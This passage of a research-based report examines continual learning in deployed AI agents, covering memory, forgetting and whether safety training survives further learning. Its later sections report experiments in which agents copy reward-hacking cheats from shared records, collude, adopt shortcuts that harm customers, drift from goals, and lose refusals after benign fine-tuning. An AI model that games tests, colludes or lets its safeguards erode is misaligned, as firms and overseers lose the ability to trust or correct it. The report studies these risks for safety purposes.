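The mentor's policy is fixed in Plaut and colleagues' theorems, but the firm's managers will handle invoices differently once the software or the expense rules change. An agent that recorded the old answers would find a similar invoice in its records and repeat an outdated action without asking. Adding the date to the input would make the policy fixed again but would also move each month's inputs further from the recorded ones. The bound on the number of questions grows with the greatest distance between inputs, so on a long enough stream the bound would no longer limit how often the agent asks.

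The mentor must also be very safe. If a manager has a one-in-a-million chance per round of approving something ruinous, the chance of surviving a million rounds is about 37%, and the theorem guarantees the agent nothing better. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no nearly safe mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. A manager who has to answer 100,000 questions may also get tired and start approving requests without reading them, a change that a fixed policy can't represent.

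Useful measures of similarity are just as hard to obtain. Two invoices can be identical except for one digit of the bank account number, and that digit may be the only sign of fraud. A fraudster would look for cases that the measure gets wrong. The theory works with any representation of the inputs in which similar cases carry similar risks, and the agent needs only the distance to the nearest recorded case. But Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to perfect detection of unfamiliar situations, which remains a major open problem.

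Finally, the agent must know how long it will run, because the threshold for asking depends on T. If the threshold is fixed, the bound on total risk grows as the agent keeps working. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues note that a standard trick removes the need to know T: the agent plans for one period, then for another twice as long, and so on. This keeps average regret low, but the risks of successive periods add up. With one input dimension, the bounds for periods of one, two and four million rounds are about 3.2%, 2.7% and 2.2%, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Over an unlimited life, the bounds add up to about 20%. Bringing that total below 1% would require a first period of about 160 billion rounds, with a threshold so strict that the agent would ask about almost everything in its early years.

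## How language models learn and forget after deployment

The office assistant can learn on the job by writing notes for itself or by having its weights trained further. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells agents that learn from notes. Cursor Tab, the code-suggestion system described earlier, instead learns by having its weights trained on users' reactions. The two kinds of learning can fail in different ways.

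### Notes and consolidation

Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets a Claude model save notes in storage that the developer controls and read them in later sessions. In April 2026, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* announced a similar ability in Anthropic's service for running agents. It quotes a customer who reports 97% fewer first-pass errors, but a testimonial is weaker evidence than a controlled test.

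Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes dreaming, a scheduled process that runs between sessions. It reads past sessions and stored notes, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and reorganises the notes. A firm using the agents can apply the changes automatically or review them first. Dreaming was still a research preview when SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on it on 6 May. According to Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools, each run takes one set of notes and up to 100 session transcripts, and writes a separate new set of notes. A firm could therefore test the new notes before replacing the old ones.

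Notes don't change the weights, so they can't cause the kind of forgetting that the linear theory describes. But the whole system can still lose a skill if a note is wrong or outdated, or if the assistant doesn't find the note when it needs it.

### Forgetting in the weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate a fixed set of example answers. On-policy reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model produce its own answers and makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that on-policy RL does as well as SFT on a new task while forgetting less.

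Its explanation is that a new task usually has many good solutions, and RL tends to find one close to the original model. The paper measures closeness by the KL divergence on the new task. For one request it is

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) ln(π₀(y)/π(y)), summed over the possible answers y,

where π₀ gives the original model's probabilities and π the trained model's.

Suppose the assistant can answer an expenses question in three ways, two of them correct. An idealised form of RL raises the probability of both correct answers by the same factor. SFT on examples that all use the less common correct answer raises the probability of that answer only.

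| Model | Wrong answer | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| After RL | 2% | 73.5% | 24.5% | 1.68 |
| After SFT | 2% | 2% | 96% | 2.63 |

Both trained models are right 98% of the time, but SFT has moved further from the original.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that in the *RL's Razor* experiments, the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. This measure would be useful to the firm because it needs only data from the new task, whereas the computable bounds on forgetting described earlier need fresh examples from old tasks.

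Later tests gave less support to the link between drift and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, so a linear relationship explains only about 27% of the variation. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained with RL forgot less than a model trained with SFT, even though its KL divergence was larger. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two models that had drifted almost equally far by a different measure. The model trained with SFT retained 83% of its earlier performance, while the model that learned from a teacher's feedback on its own outputs retained 95%.

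The evidence that training on a model's own outputs reduces forgetting is therefore stronger than the evidence for the KL explanation. However, less forgetting may only reflect less learning. In the same small experiment, RL reduced scores on other tests by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, but it raised the score on the mathematics task by only 2.4 points.

The source of the examples also affects how much a model forgets during SFT. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), two models learned from answers written by a larger Qwen model. The Gemma model forgot much more broadly than the Qwen model, whose own answers were presumably more like the larger model's. On one science test outside the training material, the Qwen model trained with SFT even scored higher than the models trained with RL.

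RL's advantage may not last through a long series of tasks. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models on a sequence of reasoning tasks that combined text and images, and found catastrophic forgetting with both methods. A standard KL penalty, meant to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, didn't prevent the forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, isn't a reliable remedy either. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA sometimes damages earlier abilities about as much as full fine-tuning.

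### Comparing an agent with itself

An agent can do well all year without learning anything, because its original model was already good. To measure what experience adds, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each agent twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh each time. The normalised gain is

(average score with experience − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without).

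An agent that scores 40% without experience and 55% with it has a gain of 25%, because it has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.

The benchmark covers six kinds of work, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure table names and gets a higher reward for using fewer queries. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent learned is now wrong.

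The simplest method, which keeps the whole history in the model's context, did best overall. The table compares its gain with the gain from a notepad the model maintains for itself.

| Model | Full history | Notepad |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

The advantage wasn't universal. Gemini did slightly better with the notepad, and Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories automatically, gave GPT-5.4 a gain of 20.2%. ACE, which maintains a written playbook, gave the same model only 8.6% and cost more than three times as much as keeping the full history.

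Asawa and colleagues also measured the gain on the first problem after each change of conditions separately from the gain on later problems. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried the most knowledge across changes, while agents with the full history adapted faster afterwards. Although the notepad agent's overall gain was lower, its advantage could matter to a firm whose conditions change often. Over a year, a full history would also exceed the model's context window.

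Newer models use notes better. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) returned to the database task. 杨's *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 recorded only untested guesses, while the later Opus 5 stored earlier answers, warnings about traps and rules it had checked. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gained substantially from their notes.

### Familiar puzzles and new ones

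*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests whether experience helps with new tasks as well as familiar ones. The learner receives 200 puzzles, and in each it must transform a grid of coloured squares by an unstated rule. There are 25 rules, and each appears eight times with a new grid, often after a long gap. The penalty is 1 point for a wrong answer or a request for a worked example, and 16 points for an unsolved puzzle. After the 200 puzzles, the researchers freeze the learner and test it on 100 new puzzles that use the old rules and 100 that use rules it has not seen.

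The table shows how much of the cost each learner saved compared with a copy of itself that kept nothing between puzzles. Qwen3.5-9B is a small model, and GLM-5.3 Flash is stronger.

| What the learner keeps | Model | Saving on old rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | Qwen | −1% | −1% |
| Its own notes | GLM | 25% (three runs) | 0% |
| Worked examples only | Qwen | 37% | −1% |
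| Worked examples only | GLM | 44% | −2% |
| Notes, with expert guidance | GLM | 74% | 7% |
| Trained weights | Qwen | 57% | 29% |

Both models' own notes saved less than a simple program that stored the worked examples and showed them again. One reason was that the software often failed to retrieve the right note. GLM had written a rule for every puzzle type, but the software displayed only six notes and chose them before receiving the next puzzle. The right rule appeared only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle type returned.

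The expert guidance was to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples, save it and reuse it. This nearly tripled GLM's saving on old rules, so GLM was able to use notes well but didn't do so unprompted. The 7% saving on new rules was too small to distinguish from chance.

Only training the model's weights clearly helped with new rules. Qwen attempted the puzzles itself and learned to respond as GLM would have in the situations Qwen reached. Part of the improvement came from learning to operate the software. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles with the software and 31 without it. After training it solved 47 to 52, more than it had solved even without the software, so it had also become better at the puzzles.

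This method needs a stronger teacher, and the teacher had expert guidance that Qwen never received. Both final tests used only puzzles, so they don't show whether the training damaged Qwen's unrelated abilities.

### When notes help

Memory helped more in other tests. *SCLATE* (2026) ran ten models through 346 rounds of simulated work, and every memory set-up beat the same software without memory. But adding a separate memory system to software that already kept notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. Some of these tasks depended on procedures from earlier sessions, which an agent can write down directly, whereas in *Continual-ARC* the agent had to work out each rule before it could save anything useful.

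How tasks relate to each other therefore affects what a memory test measures. *AGENTCL* criticises earlier benchmarks for using naive sequences of tasks with little analysis of how they relate. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), AgentCL instead builds controlled sequences in coding, research and language reasoning to test whether agents can combine what they learned on different tasks.

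Anthropic's study also examined what models record. In the video game *Pokémon Red*, the older Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 files in 10,000 steps and won one badge. Fable 5 kept nine files of plans and tested rules and won four badges. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports ten files instead of nine. Because these are different models, Fable 5's better play may be due more to general ability than to better notes.

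In another of Anthropic's tests, agents answered 25 questions about a large collection of company documents. A Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), reports that Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria with search and an organised wiki, and 53% with search alone. The wiki brought no clear benefit on a task where one document usually contained the answer.

Agents can lose information when several of them write to the same notes. Lorica describes a contract-analysis task in which agents edited one table at the same time, and only 41 of the 57 facts they needed survived. Giving each contract its own page preserved all 57.

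### Interference without weight changes

A note that helps an agent with one kind of task can cause mistakes in another. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, tested this on 12 rounds of code repair with several recurring families of task. They compared an agent that drew on one shared memory with one that saw only the notes from the current family. With the same notes stored, limiting the agent to the current family's notes raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816.

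In another 27 pairs of streams in random order, separate memories beat the shared memory by 0.063 and beat an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055. The shared memory was about 0.008 worse than not learning at all. For the office assistant, this suggests storing advice on travel bookings separately from advice on invoices, although strict separation would stop the assistant from applying a useful lesson from one to the other.

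### Outdated memories

When the firm changes its expense rules in October, the assistant's September notes are still relevant to every expense claim, but they are now wrong. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such notes can make an agent perform worse than one with no memory.

They simulated streams of 160 tasks, with 50 random versions of each. In one kind of stream, the correct tool for a job changed without warning, and in another a user's preferences changed. They used a fixed program instead of a language model so that differences in results came only from the memory. The table gives success rates during the period when the old information was wrong.

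| Memory | Correct tool | User preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every entry active | 21.0% | 13.8% |
| None | 30.9% | 83.7% |
| Withdraws contradicted entries | 95.0% | 87.2% |

The reason is simple. Let ξ be the probability that the agent retrieves the outdated entry, η the probability that it then follows it, and b the benefit of its other, still correct entries. Memory does more harm than good if

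ξη > b.

If the old expense rule appears in 60% of cases and the assistant follows it in half of those, the rule adds 30 percentage points of error. The assistant's other notes would have to prevent at least as many errors to offset this.

Replacing an old entry with the latest one worked well when the stream stated new facts directly. This method failed in the tool test, with a success rate of 21.0%, because it replaced an entry only after a different tool had succeeded. An agent that keeps following the old entry may never discover that tool.

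TEPA instead withdraws an entry when evidence against it builds up, but keeps it in an archive. After s successes and f failures, it estimates the entry's reliability as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) and withdraws the entry if this falls below 0.3. This rule alone would react very slowly to a change, because an entry with 100 past successes would need 235 failures before TEPA withdrew it. TEPA therefore also checks the recent success rate, once it has at least three outcomes.

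Even the faster check needs some failures before it can detect an outdated entry. That is acceptable when the agent is choosing a tool, but if the entry is a supplier's old bank account, each failure sends a payment to the wrong account. TEPA also depends on matching entries that concern the same thing. On questions that required combining several facts, its accuracy fell to 4%. Over the whole preference stream, the version that also tested new entries before using them did no better than having no memory, so withdrawing bad entries prevented harm but added no measurable benefit.

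The simulation shows how outdated notes cause harm, but not how often a real language model would follow them. Tests suggest that real models do have this problem. Asawa and colleagues often saw models keep early, incorrect beliefs about the database despite feedback that their answers were wrong. In Anthropic's *Pokémon Red* test, the model kept going in circles because of a wrong note about a building's location, until dreaming compared the note with the original record and corrected it.

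Existing memory products also differ in how they handle changed facts. *StaleBench* (2026) found a different fault in each of the four systems it tested. Graphiti, for example, records which facts are outdated but doesn't use that information when it retrieves them. In another system, ERASE, a capable model answered 98% of questions correctly when updates used a subject's full name, but 81% when they used a short form, because the system often failed to find the entry it should have replaced. An assistant could make the same mistake if an email calls a supplier "Acme" but the assistant's records use the full company name.

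### What research on agent memory neglects

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on agents whose stored information affects later behaviour. They found much more research on storing and retrieving information than on controlling, repairing or giving it up. They call rollback, the ability to undo a bad change, the rarest capability.

An agent may store passwords, permissions, unfinished tasks and promises to other people, as well as notes. An accurate note can still be unsafe if it lets the agent use a permission that someone has since withdrawn. Deleting information is also difficult, because a summary or a learned procedure may preserve it after the original record is gone.

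Rollback requires the firm to know which notes came from a bad source and which actions relied on them. If a fraudulent email led the assistant to save false bank details, the firm must delete that note and also find any summaries that copied the details and any payments that used them.

### Comparing the evidence with the theory

Tests of language models agree with the theory on some broad points. In the linear model, tasks that depend on separate directions in weight space can neither interfere with nor help one another. Cheng and colleagues' separate memories prevented interference in a similar way. In *Continual-ARC*, the notes were mostly specific to one rule and didn't help with new ones, while training shared weights did help. Shared weights also make forgetting possible, as *RL Forgets!* found.

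The prediction that moderately similar tasks can cause more forgetting than very similar or unrelated ones is still largely untested in deployed agents. A test would have to vary task similarity in small steps while holding difficulty constant. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, for reinforcement learning in general, nobody had yet quantified how forgetting depends on similarity.

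The order of tasks also matters in theory. Tasks that keep returning give a learner chances to correct old errors, while a slow change in one direction can cause nearly total forgetting. *Continual-ARC* mainly tests the first case, because every rule returns eight times. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) tests three ways of improving an agent's notes and instructions on changing streams. Lenton and colleagues cite it as evidence of severe forgetting when tasks drift.

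TEPA's results fit the theory of when to discard old data, because the memory helped while conditions were stable and became a handicap after they changed. However, none of these tests measured how long a change must last before an agent would do better to start with empty notes.

The streams are also short. If the office assistant handles 50 requests a day, the 200 puzzles in *Continual-ARC* equal four days of work, and the 346 rounds in SCLATE equal about a week. The longest task in *Continual Learning Bench* has 90 problems, which is less than two days of work.

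## Whether safe behaviour survives further learning

A language model usually acquires most of its skills before developers train it to refuse harmful requests. If the model then keeps learning, new tasks may overwrite this safety training, as they may overwrite any earlier task. An assistant that spends a year learning to process invoices could become less likely to refuse a fraudulent one, just as it could forget how to book travel.

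Losing safe behaviour differs from ordinary forgetting in two ways. First, it may be harder to notice. If the assistant forgets how to book travel, the next manager who needs a flight will notice, but harmful requests are rare, so nobody may find out that its response to them has changed until a real one arrives. Second, the assistant's aims can change while its skills remain intact. If it earns praise for approving invoices quickly, it may stop looking for forged ones, even though a test would show that it can still recognise them as well as before.

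Both are forms of drift, a gradual change in an agent's behaviour or aims during deployment. Experiments on drift nearly always measure behaviour, which is only indirect evidence about aims.

### Harmless training data

Qi and colleagues (2024) showed that fine-tuning on as few as ten adversarial examples can compromise a model's safety training, and that even harmless data can weaken it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how little harmless data this takes. They gave two open models extra safety training on 256 examples, after which neither model complied with any harmful request in the test. They then trained all of each model's weights for five passes over 100 harmless instruction-following examples.

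| Model | Harmful requests answered, before and after | General knowledge score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% → 85.7% | 66.5% → 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% → 72.4% | 74.0% → 70.9% |

The models still had the ability to refuse. Training on ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0%. Starting the Llama model's answers with an apology cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% without any training. Guo and colleagues traced the change mostly to the final layers, where a signal for complying had come to outweigh the surviving signal for refusing. The damage is therefore easy to repair, but someone has to notice it first.

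The experiments covered only models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the training was harsh enough to lower the Llama model's general-knowledge score by 14 points. A gentler method, LoRA, mainly delayed the rise in harmful answers. With LoRA, the Llama model's rate was 24.5% after 100 examples and 58.8% after 5,000.

### Selecting safer examples

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tried to avoid training on the examples that most damage safe behaviour. The length of an example's gradient measures how strongly that example would change the model's weights. Their method, which needs no safety examples, discards examples with unusually high or low loss from each batch, then trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median length.

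They trained three models with LoRA on four tasks in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the four stages.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty for moving away from the original model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
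| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Separate weight directions for each task | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Selection by gradient | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Selection by gradient did best on all three models but needed 51% more computation. It slowed the erosion but did not stop it, since the first two models had started at about 2% and 3%.

The method may work badly for jobs that need short answers. The examples with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for those near the median, because a model that usually writes full replies must change a lot to give short ones. Much of an office assistant's work consists of short answers such as "approve" or "reject", so the filter could remove the examples the firm wants the assistant to learn from.

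Guo and colleagues also found that careful selection has limits. When they trained Llama models on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety training, the models still answered more than half of the harmful requests. This doesn't contradict Bach and colleagues' result, because Guo and colleagues ranked examples mainly by the direction of the gradient and trained all the weights. But it suggests that the damage comes partly from further training in general, not just from a few bad examples.

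### Drift with fixed weights

An agent's own notes can also weaken its safe behaviour. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent built on the 480-billion-parameter model Qwen3-Coder did three rounds of ordinary software repairs and wrote down the strategies that worked. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with those strategies in its prompt. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the strategies from that of a longer prompt, but either would matter to a firm whose assistant reads its notes before every task.

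Shao and colleagues also tested models that train on tasks they set themselves. Their safety scores fell gradually over 200 steps, with measurements every ten steps. Some of these were base models, which had little safety training to begin with. In a third experiment, leading models read records of past cases in which a shortcut, such as offering refunds nobody had asked for, had earned good feedback. Several copied the shortcut in more than 60% of 40 hand-written cases, even though this went against the interests of the customer or the firm.

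*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied how such feedback accumulates. Its agents solved mathematics problems either directly, with a penalty of 0.2 units, or with a programming tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool is therefore worth using only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or more than 10 on a hard one.

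The agents saw up to five easy problems and their rewards before facing hard ones. A small Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning to encourage tool use used the tool on 57.3% of hard problems when it had seen no easy ones. After five easy problems, its tool use on hard problems fell to 17.2% and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Without this training, the same model's tool use fell only to 24.8% and its accuracy to 50.3%. The agent had learned to skip the tool, which was sensible on easy problems, and wrongly did the same on hard ones. This failure of generalisation doesn't require any change in the agent's aims.

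In another test, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. Colluders gained 20% if enough others joined them and lost 20% otherwise, while the rest kept what they had. In one run where four colluders were enough, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When six or eight were needed, early failures reduced collusion, often almost to zero.

These agents were real language models, but the settings were highly simplified. The experiments lasted three to six rounds, and all the learning happened in the prompt, so clearing the history would presumably have undone it. Trained behaviour also persisted in one test, a bargaining game. A model that had learned to keep to its assigned role rarely broke it over six rounds, while untrained models broke theirs more and more often.

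Newer models may keep to their goals better under pressure, at least when they start from a clean history. An early evaluation of goal drift, *Technical Report* (2025), found that every agent it tested drifted more when the work was long and other goals competed with the assigned one. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents running a simulated hedge fund mostly kept to their goal under pressure. But when they continued from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted in the same direction. A firm that upgrades its assistant's model but keeps the old records could therefore pass the old assistant's habits on to the new one.

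### A simulation of long-term drift

The most dramatic figures for long deployments come from a simulation that used no real agents. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) modelled 847 multi-agent workflows over the equivalent of 3 to 18 months. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifted ones.

These numbers follow from the model's assumptions, so they don't show how often real agents drift. Some of the comparison is also circular, because Rath identifies drift using an index of twelve measures, one of which is how often people have to intervene, and then reports that systems with a low index need more intervention.

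The index is more useful as a list of things to monitor, such as changes in an agent's choice of tools, the length of its answers and how often agents disagree. Rath also proposes summarising old history, resetting unstable agents and reminding agents of examples of their early behaviour. In the simulation, the three together reduced drift by 81.5% and required 23% more computation. Reminders of early behaviour would hold back an assistant that needs to change, for example when the firm adopts new software.

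### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides controlled evidence that unwanted behaviour can spread, from 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly.

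When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Tests with planted records confirmed that the cheat itself caused the difference: adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

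Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated. A rejected cheat still shows other agents a method that passes the test. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

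Cheating carried over to new tasks under some conditions but not others. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

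The experiments never changed any model's weights, so they show how behaviour spreads through context, not how context permanently alters a model. Vaid used one type of task, planted the first cheat in most experiments and ran most experiments on a single model. It is still unknown whether an accepted cheat would have a lasting effect on a model if it entered the model's training data.

Similar events have occurred outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how cheating spread among research agents through a shared library of accepted work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports other cases in which unwanted behaviour seems to have passed between agents. It adds that the strength of the effect is unclear because the agents may already have been inclined to cheat.

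### Could continual learning change an agent's values?

The August 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that further learning could change what an agent values as well as how it behaves, and describes three ways this could happen.

The first is training data that nobody has selected with safety in mind. A developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but an agent that learns on the job trains on whatever the job rewards. The essay compares this with people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. The argument has three premises:

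- Agents will do much of their learning after deployment.
- Some jobs will reward behaviour that their developers don't want.
- Updates can move an agent far from the version that its developers tested.

The second premise is the best supported, since feedback led Shao and colleagues' agents to offer refunds that nobody wanted. The argument may not even need this premise, because Guo and colleagues found that harmless data can also weaken refusals. The first and third premises depend on a firm's choices. A firm that retrains the assistant only once a month can remove bad examples first and keep much of the control a developer has.

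The second route is reflection. An agent that notices a conflict between two of its goals may settle it by adopting a simpler and broader principle. The researcher Richard Ngo calls this value systematisation. People do it when they move from common-sense morality to utilitarianism. The office assistant might find that prompt payment conflicts with careful checking, conclude that promptness matters more, and save this in its notes as a rule to apply every day.

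The essay gives several reasons to expect such reflection. Instructions conflict, new situations arise that no instructions cover, and some developers encourage models to examine their values. It is less clear that models will reflect on whether a goal is worth pursuing, and not only on how to pursue it. The essay notes that other researchers disagree on this point, and it relies on arguments and analogies with human philosophers, not experiments. Reflection could also improve an agent's values, so it is a stronger reason to expect change than to expect harm.

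The third route is spread between copies of a model through shared memories or shared weight updates. The essay cites Alex Mallen's argument that values which seek long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they give an agent a reason to pass them on, and that most such values are dangerous. Vaid's experiments support the claim that behaviour can spread between agents, but not Mallen's explanation of why. Agents copied cheats simply because they were in the record. When the cheating agent also recommended its method in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the recommendation. The experiment tested only one kind of message about one kind of cheat, so active persuasion could still matter elsewhere.

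The three routes could reinforce one another. An assistant might learn a bad habit from its job, turn it into a general principle and save the principle where every other copy will read it. Some evidence or argument supports each step, but no experiment has yet shown the whole sequence.

The essay also points out that safety training has so far been the last step to change a model's weights. Continual learning removes this advantage. It also makes it less effective to leave dangerous information out of training data, since an agent could learn the same information later, piece by piece.

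Continual learning could also make agents safer. Memories in plain language would give people something else to monitor. Developers could retrain an agent soon after it makes a mistake, although, according to the essay, methods that teach skills well may not teach good values equally well. An agent that remembers its past actions could also explain them better, if it is honest. The essay also discusses a small amount of daily training in the model's intended character as a remedy. Guo and colleagues' success with ten safety examples makes this plausible for refusals, but an agent that refuses again has not necessarily regained its original aims.

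### Testing an agent that keeps changing

Let s_t be the assistant's state after t updates, including its weights, notes and context. Let x_t be its next experience and U its update rule, so that

s_{t+1} = U(s_t, x_t).

A test before release examines only s₀, so a good result can be extended to later states only if the firm knows something more about U. Suppose S is a set of safe states, and U(s, x) is in S for every s in S and every possible experience x. Then an agent that starts in S stays there, and one test is enough. Without such a guarantee, the firm must keep testing or find another way to predict how the assistant will change.

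#### Testing whole trajectories

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how an agent changes as it learns, as well as how it behaves at the start. Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the agent through long simulated deployments, pausing learning at intervals to measure behaviour. They would then use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed agent will change.

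If 300 independent simulated years produce no serious failure, the probability of a serious failure in any one year is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. At 50 requests a day, simulating 300 years takes about 5.5 million requests. Like the firm's December test, the result wouldn't cover changes missing from the simulation, such as April's software.

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two deeper obstacles. The first is chaos, in which small differences grow exponentially. A difference of one part in a million that doubles with every update reaches full size after 20 updates, and forecasts beyond that are worthless. The second is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour and settle into one that the simulation never reached. In Han and colleagues' collusion game, early success led to universal collusion and early failure to almost none, which suggests how this could happen.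 Good runs cannot rule out either problem, however many there are, although a single example can prove that an agent has one.

One remedy that Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest is a contractive update rule, which brings any two states closer together when both receive the same experience:

distance(U(s, x), U(s′, x)) ≤ c · distance(s, s′), with c < 1.

With c = 0.9, only 0.5% of an initial difference remains after 50 updates. This makes the agent more predictable, but it also means that two assistants, one with safety training and one without, would become nearly identical after 50 shared experiences. Under such an update rule, lasting safety has to come from the rule itself or from the experiences, because the effect of the starting state fades.

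#### Limiting how far the agent can change

A limit on the distance from the tested version is simpler, but the usual measures of distance can miss a loss of safe behaviour. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, an assistant that starts complying with every harmful request but otherwise responds as before still agrees with its earlier version on 99.9% of requests. This may help explain why the KL penalty in Bach and colleagues' experiments did so little. A stricter limit would protect more behaviour but leave less room to learn. A separate limit on changes to how the assistant responds to harmful requests would be better targeted, though it would cover only the kinds of harm that somebody has thought to include.

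#### Keeping updates legible

If the assistant learns only through written notes, people can read, edit or delete what it has learned. According to the essay, the risks are much less severe when updates are legible and bounded. But the strategies that weakened refusals in Shao and colleagues' coding agent came from routine software repairs, and a reviewer might have seen nothing wrong with them. Text is also easy to copy, which helps bad habits spread. The main drawback may be that the assistant is less capable. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher quoted in the essay, argues that truly open-ended learning, such as inventing new fields, would require changes to the weights. Most office work requires much less open-ended learning.

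#### Testing again at intervals

Regular tests require the fewest assumptions about the update rule, but they take a lot of work. Showing with 95% confidence that an assistant complies with fewer than one in 1,000 harmful requests takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Testing weekly for a year takes about 156,000 trials, and a supplier whose assistants learn separately for each customer needs that many per customer. The assistant may also behave differently if it recognises a test.

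Weekly tests could still catch a problem too late. Guo and colleagues' models lost most of their refusals after 100 examples, which is two days of work for the assistant. Bach and colleagues cite evidence that safety often changes little as the weights change, then collapses suddenly, so weekly results may give no warning before a collapse. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest circuit-breakers that pause learning or restore an earlier version when a monitor detects a problem. These limit further damage but can't recover a payment the assistant has already sent.

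The firm can avoid the gap between tests by letting one copy of the assistant learn while the staff use a fixed copy that has passed its tests. If the fixed copy also starts each session from the same approved notes, every test result applies to the version in use. The drawback is that corrections reach the staff only with the next release, so the assistant can repeat a mistake until then.
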